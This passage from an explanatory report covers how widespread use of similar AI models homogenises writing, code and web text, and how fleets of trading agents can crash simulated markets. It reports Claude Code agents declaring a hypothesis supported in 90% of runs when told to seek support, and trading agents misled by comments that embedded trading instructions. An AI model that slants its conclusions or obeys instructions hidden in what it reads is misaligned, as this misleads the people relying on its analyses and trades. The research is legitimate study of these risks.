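| 80% | 0.44 |
| 100% | 0.30 |

In this invented case, a trial with a fifth of the population would show a small gain in variety, but universal use would cut variety in half. Nguyen and colleagues found that variety peaked at partial adoption in several of the arrangements that mixed models and personas. They built their curves by combining texts from people assigned to different ways of working, not by watching adoption spread. The curves therefore leave out any influence users have on one another and any difference between people who choose an assistant and people who don't.

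### What users leave to the model

Similar wording can hide different ideas, but wording and ideas are easier to tell apart in computer code. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) studied 61,565 programs that people submitted to 285 machine-learning contests on the website Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026.

Many programs generate random numbers from a fixed value, called the seed, so that others can repeat the result. Programmers generally treat the choice of seed as unimportant, but 42 has long been popular because of a joke in a Douglas Adams novel. Among programs that set a seed, the share using 42 rose from about 42% when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% by May 2026.

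The rest of the code also became more alike in its wording. Burtch compared sequences of code within each contest. The average difference stayed at about 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1 until ChatGPT's release, then fell by 0.0017 a month, or about 0.07 over three and a half years. An embedding designed to capture what code does showed no significant change. Variable names and routines for loading data converged most, while calls to machine-learning algorithms did not converge.

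Burtch suggests that contestants may be telling the assistant which algorithm they want and leaving the routine choices to it. AI would then homogenize whatever users don't specify, which in another setting could include the main idea. Contests also reward approaches that differ from everyone else's, but those with more signs of AI use still had somewhat more similar approaches, though the association was only about half as strong as the one for wording.

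Agents can also vary their methods when they carry out a whole study. In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) asked two coding agents whether immigration reduces public support for social policy, a question that 73 human research teams had already studied with the same data. Each agent did the task twenty times. Codex's methods were as diverse as the human teams', and Claude Code tried almost three times as many analyses per run as Codex. Most of the agents' estimates were close to the human ones.

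When the prompt told Claude Code agents to look for results that supported the hypothesis, their estimates hardly changed, but the share of runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10% to 90%. If a company built such an instruction into a product, thousands of analyses could reach the same conclusion by different methods.

### The public web

If people publish these texts, the web as a whole may become less varied. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) looked for this in 33 monthly samples of English pages from the Internet Archive, from August 2022 to May 2025. By the end of that period, a detector classified about 35% of newly published sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted.

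Pages were more similar in meaning in months with more AI text, with a correlation of 0.47. The average similarity was 0.070 between two AI pages and 0.053 between two other pages. Both are far below the 0.8 in the studies of models, because random web pages are about different things.

Two AI pages are about a third more similar to each other than two human pages are, but the effect on the whole web is smaller. With AI text on 35% of pages, only about 12% of pairs consist of two AI pages. If an AI page is as similar to a human page as two human pages are to each other, the average similarity of all pairs would be about 4% higher than on a web with no AI text.

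The monthly correlation is weak evidence that AI caused the change. AI text increased through most of the period, so anything else that changed steadily, such as the mix of sites the archive collected, could produce a similar correlation. The direct comparison of AI pages with other pages does not have this problem, though AI may be more common on some subjects than others, which could affect the result.

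Dolezal and colleagues found no significant loss of variety in style. The correlation was 0.24, which could easily arise by chance in 33 months of data. The paper describes the style measure both as a comparison of embeddings and as a count of shared three-character sequences, so it is unclear how sensitive the test was. In a survey for the same paper, 83% of American adults agreed that distinct writing styles were disappearing.

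AI pages scored about twice as high for positive sentiment as other pages, and web pages were more positive on average in months with more AI text. This average can shift without any loss of variety, because every page could become a little more positive while the differences between pages stayed the same.

When developers train later models on similar pages, those models can also become more similar. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) reports small experiments in which several models trained on separate parts of the data held up better over repeated rounds of training on their own output than a single model did.

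### A tool that helps each user and hurts the group

People may keep using a shared assistant even when they would all be better off without it. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes the result of the story experiment as a social dilemma, because each writer gains while the group loses novelty. According to *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026), the computer scientists Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan had already studied this conflict for algorithms in general and shown that relying on the same algorithmic advice can benefit each user and still reduce total welfare.

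A hypothetical contest shows how this can happen. Two research groups are looking for a treatment for the same crop disease. The prize for finding one is 100, which the groups split if both succeed. A group that relies on its own ideas succeeds half the time, independently of the other group. An AI assistant's suggestion works 70% of the time, but the assistant gives both groups the same one, so if both use it, they succeed or fail together.

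| | First group's average prize | Second group's average prize | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use their own ideas | 37.5 | 37.5 | 75 |
| Only the first uses the assistant | 52.5 | 32.5 | 85 |
| Both use the assistant | 35 | 35 | 70 |

Each group wins more on average with the assistant, whatever the other group does. But if both use it, each wins an average of 35, compared with 37.5 if neither does, and the chance that anyone finds a treatment falls from 75% to 70%. When the second group also switches to the assistant, its average winnings rise by 2.5 and the first group's fall by 17.5.

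The problem is that the groups share a suggestion, not that the assistant's suggestions are bad. If it gave the groups independent suggestions that were just as good, at least one group would succeed 91% of the time. The best outcome with a shared suggestion is for only one group to use it, but the other group would then have to settle for a smaller prize.

### Shared and personalized assistants

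Thejaswi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to writing style. In their model, each author has a preferred style, which is a set of frequencies for words and phrases. Authors repeatedly see the assistant's suggestions and move toward a compromise between their preferred style and the assistant's. The assistant may stay fixed, learn from everyone's writing, or learn partly from its own user.

Suppose Ana and Ben each choose between "however" and "but". Without an assistant, Ana chooses "however" 20% of the time and Ben chooses it 80% of the time. Their assistant starts out using "however" 60% of the time, and each author gives equal weight to their own preference and the assistant's example. In the long run, the model's equations give these results.

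| Assistant | Ana | Ben | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 80% | 60 points |
| Shared and fixed | 40% | 70% | 30 points |
| Shared, learns from both authors | 35% | 65% | 30 points |
| Personal, learns half from its own author and half from both | 30% | 70% | 40 points |
| Personal, learns only from its own author | 20% | 80% | 60 points |

Retraining a shared assistant on its users' writing changes the style they move toward but doesn't bring their styles any closer together. How different their styles remain depends on how strongly they follow the assistant and how much of its training is personal. An assistant trained only on one person's writing eventually writes like that person, so following it no longer changes their style. If some users followed a shared assistant completely, they would all end up writing like it.

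Following a shared style can make authors' texts clearer and reduce errors. In a model by Thejaswi and colleagues, authors choose how far to conform by weighing these benefits against the value they place on their own distinctive style. They ignore its value to others, so they can conform more than is best for the group. The resulting loss can be arbitrarily large if distinctiveness is valuable enough. The model includes no measurement of that value, and its simulations use invented authors, so it does not settle whether real writers already conform too much.

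## Trading agents that act alike

Trading agents decide by themselves what to buy and sell, and when many of them act alike, timing matters. If several hundred sell the same share within a few minutes, the price may collapse, but the same orders spread over an hour may hardly move it. By contrast, it makes little difference whether a million assistants suggest the same metaphor for time in one afternoon or over a year.

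### How an order moves a price

At any moment, buyers want only a limited number of shares at close to the current price, so a large sale uses up the best bids and the remaining shares go to buyers who offer less. The amount by which an order moves the price is called its price impact. It is small in a deep market, which has many willing buyers and sellers, and large in a thin one.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated a market for a single stock worth $100 a share. In calm conditions, selling 300 shares lowers the price by 12 cents. Bargain hunters then buy 80 shares a second for every dollar the price is below $100, so the price recovers half the drop in about 21 seconds.

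Suppose a broker accepts an AI agent's order only if it would move the price by 0.25% or less. An order to sell 300 shares would move the price by 0.12%, so it passes. If 400 agents each place such an order, all 400 orders pass, and the agents sell 120,000 shares in total. The table shows how far the price falls if they sell at an even rate and price impact stays the same as in a calm market.

| Time in which the agents sell | Largest fall in the price |
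|---|---|
| One hour | $0.42 |
| Ten minutes | $2.50 |
| Four minutes | $6.25 |
| One minute | $21 |
| One second | $48 |

Over ten minutes, the agents sell 200 shares a second. The price falls until it is $2.50 too low, because the bargain hunters then buy 200 shares a second too. This $2.50 is Nε/δ, the level at which a change settles when a fraction δ of it fades each period. Here the period is one second, new orders lower the price by Nε = 8 cents each second, and δ is 3.2%.

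A stricter limit on each order would change little. If the broker limited each order's impact to 0.05%, each agent could sell its 300 shares in three orders of 100. As long as all the orders still arrived within four minutes, the price would again fall by $6.25.

In a panic, buyers become scarce, so the same order moves the price further. Wang and Saxena therefore let price impact rise up to fivefold as price swings grow, which makes the crashes in their simulation deeper than one would expect from the table.

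### Crashes before AI agents

The best-known case of computers selling together is the flash crash of May 6, 2010. American share prices fell by about 9%, erasing nearly a trillion dollars in value, and recovered within the hour. One trader's large sell program was running at the time, and buyers became scarcer as prices swung more. Ross and colleagues cite the episode as an example of algorithms with similar rules of thumb acting in unison.

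In 2013, hackers posted a false report of explosions at the White House from the Associated Press's Twitter account. Automated systems sold on that headline, and the market lost $136 billion within minutes, according to Wang and Saxena. In 2000, when computers did far less of the trading, a fake press release about the technology company Emulex wiped out $2.2 billion of the company's value in 16 minutes.

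Similar strategies still move real markets. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) notes that hedge funds in many government bond markets borrow heavily and pursue similar strategies. Some of them cut their borrowing in 2026, and this appears to have contributed to a rise in French bond yields, which go up when bond prices fall. Little of the disturbance spread to other countries' bonds.

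### Do more capable models trade more alike?

Language models could make this kind of agreement more common. Ross and colleagues gave seven models each of 64 market situations five times and averaged each model's answers. The situations differed in the recent price trend, volatility, analysts' opinions, and the gap between the share's price and its estimated true value.

Any sensible trader buys a share that costs less than it is worth, so some agreement between models is expected. To remove it, Ross and colleagues fitted a line that predicts each model's orders from the gap between price and value. They then compared the part of the orders that the line didn't predict, for all 21 pairs of models.

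The leftovers were more alike in pairs of models that scored higher on general capability tests. Whether the two models came from the same company made no clear difference. Capability and company together explained about half of the variation between pairs. If this holds more widely, a bank that buys its models from several developers would gain little independence.

With only seven models, each appears in six of the 21 pairs, so one unusual model could shape much of the trend. The leftovers also include reasonable reactions to the price trend or to analysts' opinions. Any shared influence that the analysis doesn't remove counts as correlation, as with exam questions that every model finds easy.

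The leftover part of a single model's orders had a variance of 0.021. Averaging over more models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, because the leftover parts are correlated across models. These figures imply an average correlation of about 0.48, so averaging over even an unlimited number of such traders would reduce the variance only about as much as averaging over two independent ones.

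### Good and bad information

Ross and colleagues then let models trade in a simulated market. The share's true value started at $100, jumped to $120 a third of the way through, and dropped to $90 after two-thirds. At first, all traders bought and sold at random. The researchers replaced a growing fraction of them with copies of a single model and measured the tracking error, the average distance between the price and the true value.

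With all three models tested, the tracking error fell as the share of AI traders grew. Once AI had replaced all the random traders, the error was $1.33 with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, $1.69 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and $2.10 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Gemini did best because it placed the largest orders when the price was wrong. Sonnet, the most capable of the three, traded the most cautiously and corrected the price the least.

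In another version, every agent read eight comments in each round, all claiming that the estimate of the share's value was 25–30% too high. When the true value jumped to $120, an agent that believed the comments would think the share was worth only about $92 to $96, so it would sell at $100 when it should have been buying.

With only AI traders in this market, the tracking error was five to seven times as large as with only random traders, which did not read the comments and so could not be misled by them. Haiku's orders pushed the price toward the true value 54% of the time, Gemini's 68% and Sonnet's 42%. When the comments mixed vague good and bad news, all three models pushed the price toward the true value every time.

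The misleading comments also instructed the agents to trade on the lower estimate, so the experiment partly tests whether models follow instructions hidden in the text they read. An agent that treated market commentary only as evidence might do better.

Ross and colleagues point out other simplifications. The market has only one stock, and its true value doesn't depend on what the traders do. All the agents start with the same amount of cash and the same number of shares, so they run out of one or the other at similar times, and this was the main source of the behavior that different models shared. The researchers ran each setting of the basic market five times and each setting with commentary three times. Sonnet 4.6, the most capable model they used, is well behind the best models of late 2026.

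Their market also can't show how large a fleet has to be to cause a crash. The price moves in proportion to net orders divided by the number of traders, so doubling the number of identical agents doesn't change how far it moves. The experiment therefore measures the effect of replacing other traders with AI traders, but not the effect of adding more AI traders.

### How many agents cause a crash

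Wang and Saxena looked for that number. They began by asking three newer models what to do with 300 shares in different market conditions. Some prompts included an unsourced headline saying that regulators were investigating the company's accounts. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna sold in 77% of the cases with the headline, and deepseek-v4-flash and gemini-3.5-flash sold in all of them. When the models sold, they nearly always sold the entire holding in one order.

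Wang and Saxena then simulated up to 800 agents that traded with the measured frequencies. Each agent made a decision every four minutes, which is how long a popular open-source trading system took to reach one. In the simulation, a flash crash meant any price fall to at least 5% below the true value.

With no agents in the market, the headline lowered the price by 0.1%. With 100 DeepSeek agents, it caused a flash crash in 2% of runs. That rose to 30% with 150 agents, 92% with 200, and 100% with 300 or more. The other two models gave similar results.

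Together, the three hundred agents owned only 90,000 shares. In the same market, another seller could sell 120,000 shares over ten minutes and lower the price by just 2.6%. The agents lowered the price more with fewer shares because they all sold within one four-minute cycle, faster than the bargain hunters could buy.

Wang and Saxena changed one feature of the simulation at a time to see whether the crash depended on it. The table shows the share of DeepSeek-agent runs that crashed after the headline.

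| Change to the simulation | 200 agents | 400 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Agents use three different models | 92% | 100% |
| Agents act for five types of investor | 4% | 100% |
| Only half of the agents see the headline | 0% | 100% |
| Each agent splits its sale into four orders | 0% | 100% |
| Twice as many bargain hunters | 0% | 100% |
| Agents decide at different intervals, from 1 to 10 minutes | 0% | 13% |

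Most of these changes only raise the number of agents needed to crash the market. Mixing models hardly helps, because all three sell in response to the headline. Giving agents different decision intervals helps most, because it spreads the same sales over a longer time, but 600 such agents still crashed the market in 97% of runs.

The agents could also make a price fall worse without false news. DeepSeek agents tended to sell after a large price drop if their holdings had already lost money. When another seller caused a drop that would have been 2.6% without them, 300 DeepSeek agents turned it into a flash crash in 94% of runs. When the simulation included a crash as large as the one in 2010, 400 DeepSeek agents deepened it from 9.2% to 17.3%. Luna agents never traded on price changes alone, so they made neither fall worse.

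These results are less certain than those for the headline, because Wang and Saxena had only nine answers from each model for each market condition. By resampling those answers, they estimated that 300 DeepSeek agents could turn the small drop into a crash in anywhere from 40% to 100% of runs, and 800 Gemini agents in anywhere from 0% to 100%.

The models also differed in how easily a hoax fooled them. Wang and Saxena replayed the 2013 White House report with "the President" in place of Barack Obama's name. DeepSeek and Gemini sold in nearly every case, while Luna almost always kept its shares, usually explaining that the report needed confirmation. With Obama's name restored, Gemini sold in only 28% of cases and often mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. It had apparently learned about that hoax in training, which wouldn't protect it against a new one. All three models sold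 every time they were given the Emulex press release.

The simulated market resembles one for a thinly traded stock, and every agent in it owns that stock. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash in every run. Robinhood, an American brokerage for individual investors, had reported more than 150,000 accounts with trading agents by September 2026. About 1% of those accounts would be enough to cause a crash in the deeper market, but only if they all owned the stock and followed the same model.

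### What happens in real markets

Financial firms already use AI agents widely but rarely let them trade. In October 2026, two British regulators, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, published a survey of AI use. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents had deployed agents, but only 2% had given any of them broad autonomy. Fewer than 10% expected their current or planned agents to carry out high-impact tasks such as executing trades. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) adds that the detailed findings come from 105 firms and don't represent the whole sector.

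JPMorgan, Goldman Sachs, Citadel and Bridgewater do not let AI make trading decisions on its own, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026). HK01's *代理型AI席捲金融業* reports that 30% of institutions surveyed by a regulator in Hong Kong used agents, including for some trading-related activities. In June 2026, the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulation internationally, found that firms were using agents for fraud detection, customer service and back-office work, according to CNA's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance*.

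Most of the regulators' warnings are therefore about what agents could do. Michael Barr of the US Federal Reserve said in February 2025 that generative AI could lead to herding and greater volatility, as Treasury & Risk's *AI's Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reported. He repeated the concern in November 2026. By then, 87% of the people the Federal Reserve had surveyed named AI as a salient risk to the financial system, according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. But the respondents cited cyberattacks, the financing of AI companies and a possible slowdown in AI earnings, so the survey is weak evidence about trading agents.

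The Bank of England's tone has changed more. In October 2025, Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, told a parliamentary committee that the Bank currently saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets, though herding was a possible one (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). A year later, he warned that trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and make it harder to find buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

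Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that investors were mainly using AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that the use of autonomous agents could rise rapidly. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements to study whether agents would herd. The Business Times' *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents risk triggering market meltdowns* reports that they are also considering ways to halt trading across the whole market.

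AI could make trades more alike even if people still make the final decisions. If analysts at many firms ask the same few models about the same news, their clients may end up selling together. In the British survey, 54% of the firms' relationships with model providers were with the three largest providers. But the survey did not measure whether those firms' trades had become more similar, and the evidence that AI agents can cause a crash still comes from simulations.

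### One order among many

A trade's effect on the price is much easier to measure than a web page's effect on a future language model. The price moves almost at once, so an impact penalty could include that change without simulating months of events.

However, the penalties would not match the fall in the price. Suppose each agent's penalty equals the price impact of its own order in a calm market. The penalties for the 400 sales of 300 shares then total 400 × 12 cents, or $48, whether the price falls by 42 cents over an hour or by $48 in a second. The linear penalties on the gardens added up to the whole fall in the water table only because the water didn't come back. A trade's effect on the price fades within a minute or two, so the size of the fall depends on how many other agents have just sold.

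A penalty based only on the price an hour later would not reflect the crash. The bargain hunters would have pushed the price back up to $100 by then, although the investors whose agents sold at the bottom would still have their losses.

The broker from the earlier example could recalculate price impact every second. Once the swings had slightly more than doubled the price impact, an order to sell 300 shares would exceed the 0.25% limit, and the broker would reject it. This would stop some later sales, unless the agents split them into smaller orders, but it could not undo the earlier sales that had made the price swing.

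Human approval of large trades has the same weakness. The Financial Stability Board's draft guidelines suggest such approval for transactions above certain thresholds, CNA reports. If the threshold were $50,000, nobody would review any of the 400 sales, because each is worth $30,000 (300 shares at $100), even though together they are worth $12 million.

In a test on historical data, four hundred copies could each sell at the recorded price, because past prices can't react to their orders. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 trading systems tested with historical data, simulations, benchmarks or live trading. Only 47 of the tests reported explicit transaction costs, and the review lists market impact among the unsolved problems.

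Even a precaution that protects one investor can do harm when a whole group uses it. A stop-loss order automatically sells a holding once its price falls to a chosen level. When Wang and Saxena gave every agent a stop-loss at 3%, the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks, because each wave of sales triggered the next. When agents instead had to stop trading and keep their shares after the same loss, they no longer deepened either of the two falls that began without a headline.

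Each agent can also use the price to roughly gauge what the others are doing. Wang and Saxena tested a rule that froze all of the agents' new orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp price fall, without waiting for a language model to decide. With 400 agents, the rule reduced the average fall after the false headline from about 9.6% to 1.1%. It also caused false alarms, halting DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and Gemini agents 2.4 times in an hour with no shock.

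The trading pause that American exchanges use never started in the 300 headline runs with 200 or 400 agents. It starts when the price moves too far from its average over the last five minutes, but the sales were spread over four minutes, so that average fell along with the price. Without the pause, 400 DeepSeek agents sold 63% of their investors' shares at least 5% below the shares' true value. An agent that sold alone on the same headline would have received almost $100 a share.

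## When the changed environment leaves the agent's training-time model

Several hundred trading agents that sell on the same headline create a market unlike the one they learned from, and drivers can change a road in the same way. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste et al., 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an accident has partly blocked the main road as people leave a concert, and a navigation app predicts that a small country road will be faster. So many drivers take the country road that it becomes congested, and the prediction is wrong.

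The economist Oskar Morgenstern described this problem in 1928, arguing that any forecast with enough authority would change the economy and so invalidate itself, as Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) recount in their survey *Performative Prediction*. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true. If the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) brought the idea to machine learning in a paper also titled *Performative Prediction*, which calls a prediction performative if it changes what it predicts.

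### A model that changes its own data

Machine learning normally assumes that data come from a fixed distribution, whatever the model does. Perdomo and colleagues replace the fixed distribution with D(θ), the distribution of data once a model with parameters θ is in use.

Suppose a trip on the country road takes 20 minutes when the app predicts 20. If the app predicts less, each phone running it becomes slightly more likely to send its driver there. For every minute below 20, one phone lengthens the average trip by 0.000006 minutes, so 100,000 phones lengthen it by 0.6 minutes. With a prediction of θ minutes, the trip takes

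20 + 0.6 × (20 − θ)

Before the app existed, the road took 10 minutes. The first version therefore predicts 10, and the trip takes 26.

The sensitivity L limits how strongly the data respond to the model. It is the smallest number for which

W(D(θ), D(θ′)) ≤ L · |θ − θ′|

holds for every pair of models. W is the earth mover's distance, the average distance that data points have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here L is 0.6, because changing the prediction by one minute changes every trip by 0.6 minutes.

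The app's developer will probably retrain it on the new trips. The second version then predicts 26 minutes, so drivers avoid the route and the trip takes 16.4. Later versions predict 16.4, 22.2 and 18.7, and the predictions settle at 20. Each error is 60% as large as the one before.

Perdomo and colleagues proved a condition under which retraining settles like this. Training minimizes a number called the loss. Let m be the minimum curvature of the loss, and β the maximum rate at which its slope changes as the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the final model by at most Lβ/m, so the process converges if L is less than m/β. For squared error, m and β are equal, so L only has to be below 1.

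If the number of phones changes to 200,000 while the phones themselves and the training method stay the same, L is 1.2. Suppose for simplicity that a prediction of 20 minutes would still come true. A first prediction of 19 minutes then leads to trips of 21.2 minutes, and later versions of the app lead to trips of 18.6, 21.7 and 17.9 minutes. The swings grow until the app runs out of drivers to redirect.

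### Stable models and optimal models

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on the data that the stable model produces. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model. A model's performative risk is its average loss on its own data D(θ), and a performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk. On the country road, a prediction of 20 is both stable and optimal, but stable and optimal models can differ.

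Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin whose bias depends on the prediction. The same calculation applies to video recommendations. Suppose viewers would watch 60% of the cooking videos and 40% of the car videos that a platform suggests. The platform displays a video more prominently when it predicts that viewers are more likely to watch it. Each percentage point above 50 in the prediction raises the actual viewing rate by 0.3 points, and each point below 50 lowers it by 0.3.

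| Model | Prediction for cooking | Actual rate for cooking | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained before release | 60% | 63% | 0.234 |
| Stable | 64.3% | 64.3% | 0.230 |
| Optimal | 75% | 67.5% | 0.225 |

The predictions and rates for car videos mirror these. The optimal model exaggerates, but it has the smallest error because it makes viewers' choices more lopsided and so easier to predict. Minimizing performative risk therefore gives a developer an incentive to change the audience.

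Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data a stable model produces never contradict it. A stable model can still be a bad one. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) cites examples in which the stable model has the highest performative risk of any model. Such extreme cases occur only when the data respond strongly to the model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that, for suitable losses, the distance between stable and optimal models is at most proportional to L.

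### What happens past the threshold

If the data change in jumps as the model's predictions change, a stable model may not exist. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the outcome is 0 when the model predicts at least one-half and 1 when it predicts less. Repeated retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. Farina and Perdomo describe a real jump in Wisconsin, where public schools help students whose predicted chance of graduating is below a cutoff. Students just below the cutoff are much more likely to graduate than students just above it.

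Even without jumps, finding a stable model can be very hard. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that once Lβ/m is even slightly above 1, the general problem is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. This is true even when the loss is quadratic and the data shift linearly with the parameters.

Farina and Perdomo avoid this difficulty by not relying on a single model. Their learner keeps every version it has deployed and picks one at random each time. If it retrains in a way that does nearly as well as the best fixed model in hindsight, the mixture becomes stable, however the population responds. One such method, for losses with enough curvature, is to train on all past data, not just the latest. With 200,000 phones and a first prediction of 19, the later predictions are 21.2, 19.88 and 19.97, because each version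 averages out the earlier swings.

### One policy running everywhere

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a developer generally uses one predictive model for many people at once. The parameters θ therefore describe what every copy does, and D(θ) describes a world in which all the copies do it.

A per-episode penalty is based on how much the road would change if one phone gave no advice while the other 99,999 continued as before. When the app predicts 10 minutes, that change is 0.00006 minutes, or about four milliseconds. With performative prediction, a designer can instead compare D(θ) for a prediction of 10 minutes with D(θ) for a prediction of 20, which gives a difference of six minutes. Performative prediction defines this difference but doesn't specify how much to penalize it.

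When a fleet includes models from several developers, each developer's data depend on everyone's models. Farina and Perdomo describe an earlier theorem that guarantees retraining will settle in this case if the sum of the squares of the developers' factors, Lβ/m, is below 1. If every developer's factor is 0.2, the condition holds for 24 developers but not for 25, although each factor alone is far below 1. Retraining may still settle when the condition fails. Farina and Perdomo's own result covers any number of developers if they all use suitable learning methods.

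The basic framework also assumes that the environment has no memory, so the same model always produces the same data. That works for a road that empties overnight but not for a water table that never refills. One extension, which Farina and Perdomo also describe, lets the data move only part of the way in each round:

D(now) = (1 − a) · D(before) + a · D(θ)

If a is 0.1, a tenth of the eventual shift appears in the first round after a release, and about 65% appears within ten rounds. A developer who evaluates the model early will underestimate how much it changes its data.

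### Agents whose policy changes the rules

Predictive models change data, but an agent can also change how its surroundings respond to its actions. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) introduced this problem with a framework in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy π. Its example is self-driving cars, which may change how pedestrians and other drivers behave until the streets differ from what the designers expected. *On Corruption-Robustness in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Pollatos, Mandal and Radanovic, 2025) adds the example of chatbots that alter their users' preferences.

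A policy is stable if it earns more than any other policy would in the environment it creates, with that environment held fixed, and optimal if it earns the most when the environment responds to each policy. Mandal and colleagues illustrate the difference with two actions, which could be picking orders and tidying aisles in a warehouse. If the robots spend a share x of their time tidying, picking earns 0.5 + 0.2x per step and tidying earns 0.5 − 0.2x.

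If the robots never tidy, both jobs earn 0.5, so switching jobs gains nothing and the policy is stable. If they tidy a quarter of the time, picking earns 0.55, tidying earns 0.45, and the average rises to 0.525. But if a developer retrained the robots in these tidier aisles, the new policy would drop tidying because picking earns more, and the average would fall back to 0.5.

Mandal and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a stable policy if the environment responds weakly enough to the agent's policy. Their training objective includes a regularization term that rewards the agent for spreading its visits over many states and actions. With ten states and rewards discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, the weight on this term has to be about 190 million times the sensitivity of the transition probabilities to that policy. The theorem therefore covers only environments that barely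 respond, or agents whose reward barely affects their behavior. This condition is sufficient, so retraining may also converge under milder ones.

### Change that comes from outside

Roads also change because of weather and construction, and a water table falls in a drought whether or not anyone uses an assistant. Lee and Zrnic (2026) combine the two kinds of change in *Partially Performative Prediction*. In their model, the data at time t follow

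(1 − α) · D(θ) + α · P(t)

where P(t) is a distribution that the model doesn't influence and α is its share of the data. Both P(t) and α can vary over time.

Outside data make retraining more stable because they dilute the model's influence on its next training data. The condition for convergence loosens from L < m/β to L < m/((1 − α)β). Suppose a quarter of the trips on the country road (α = 0.25) take place when the app has no effect on traffic, and these trips average 20 minutes. With 200,000 phones, the factor falls from 1.2 to 0.9, so the swings shrink instead of growing.

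If the outside data keeps changing, though, the stable model moves with it and retraining always lags behind. Lee and Zrnic's limit on the total extra error grows with the total distance the stable model moves. They tested this with credit records from 30,000 people, adding simulated applicants who adjust some of their financial details to look better to the lender. A larger outside share made retraining do worse when the outside data jumped at random, but better when that data stayed fixed.

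A developer who sees the data change may not know whether the deployed system caused it. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a hospital whose patients are getting older for reasons unrelated to its software, while a system that predicts urgency also changes when patients arrive. Withdrawing the system would reverse only the change in arrival times.

### Ten million shifts, each far inside the set

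The cautious warehouse robot planned for an uncertainty set in which the chance of a blocked aisle could be anywhere from 5% to 15%. *Online Robust Planning under Model Uncertainty* (Shazman, Lev-Yehudi and colleagues, 2025) and *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) both define such a set as all transition probabilities within a distance r of the estimated ones.

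The distance is total variation, the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into another. An environment is in the set if, for every state and action, its probabilities for the next state are within r of the estimated ones. In a robust Markov decision process, the agent maximizes its value in the worst of these environments. With rewards R between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, the best guaranteed value satisfies

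V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + 0.9 × min over P in the set of Σ P(s′) V(s′) ]

where the sum runs over every possible next state s′. As long as the real environment is in the set, the agent's true value can't be lower than this. In two test domains with inaccurate models, the method that Shazman and colleagues built on this equation had far fewer catastrophic failures than the standard one.

Suppose 10 million copies of a shopping agent collect prices from websites. A copy earns a reward of 1 at each step while the sites let it in and nothing after they block it. No site blocked the agent in training, so the estimated chance of a block is zero. The developer sets r to 0.05 to allow for a chance of up to 5% per step. But the copies' traffic leads site operators to tighten their defenses, and each copy raises every copy's chance of being blocked by 0.00000001.

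Each copy shifts the chance of a block by 0.00000001, which is a five-millionth of the set's radius. Five million copies bring the environment to the edge of the set, and 10 million raise the chance of a block to 0.1, which is 0.05 outside it. A per-episode penalty would be based on each copy's shift alone, which is far inside the set.

The result depends on all the copies pushing the same way. If each copy instead moved some other probability up or down at random, independently of the others, the total shift would typically be about 0.00003. With a correlation c of 0.01 between copies, the typical shift would be about 0.01, which is still well inside the set. It would reach the edge of the set when c is about 0.25.

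### How far the guarantee can fail

With rewards of at most 1, the most an agent can earn is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which adds up to 10. Suppose the real environment is 0.05 outside the set. Compared with the nearest environment in the set, it can move 0.05 of the probability from the best next state to the worst. That costs at most 0.05 × 10, or 0.5, and discounting by one step reduces it to 0.45. The same can happen at every later step, so the total loss is at most

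0.45 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5

The true value can therefore be no more than 4.5 below the guaranteed one, on a scale from 0 to 10.

This simple limit is too pessimistic because an agent can't fall from the best state to the worst at every step. If it falls with probability 0.05 per step and never recovers, it loses 10 − 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or about 3.1, which is the largest loss that any environment 0.05 outside the set can cause.

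The shopping agent loses less, since its guarantee already allows for some blocks. At a 5% chance of a block per step, its value is 1/(1 − 0.9 × 0.95), or 6.9, which is what the developer promised. At the actual 10%, its value is 5.3, which is 1.6 less than promised, even though no copy did anything significant under its own penalty.

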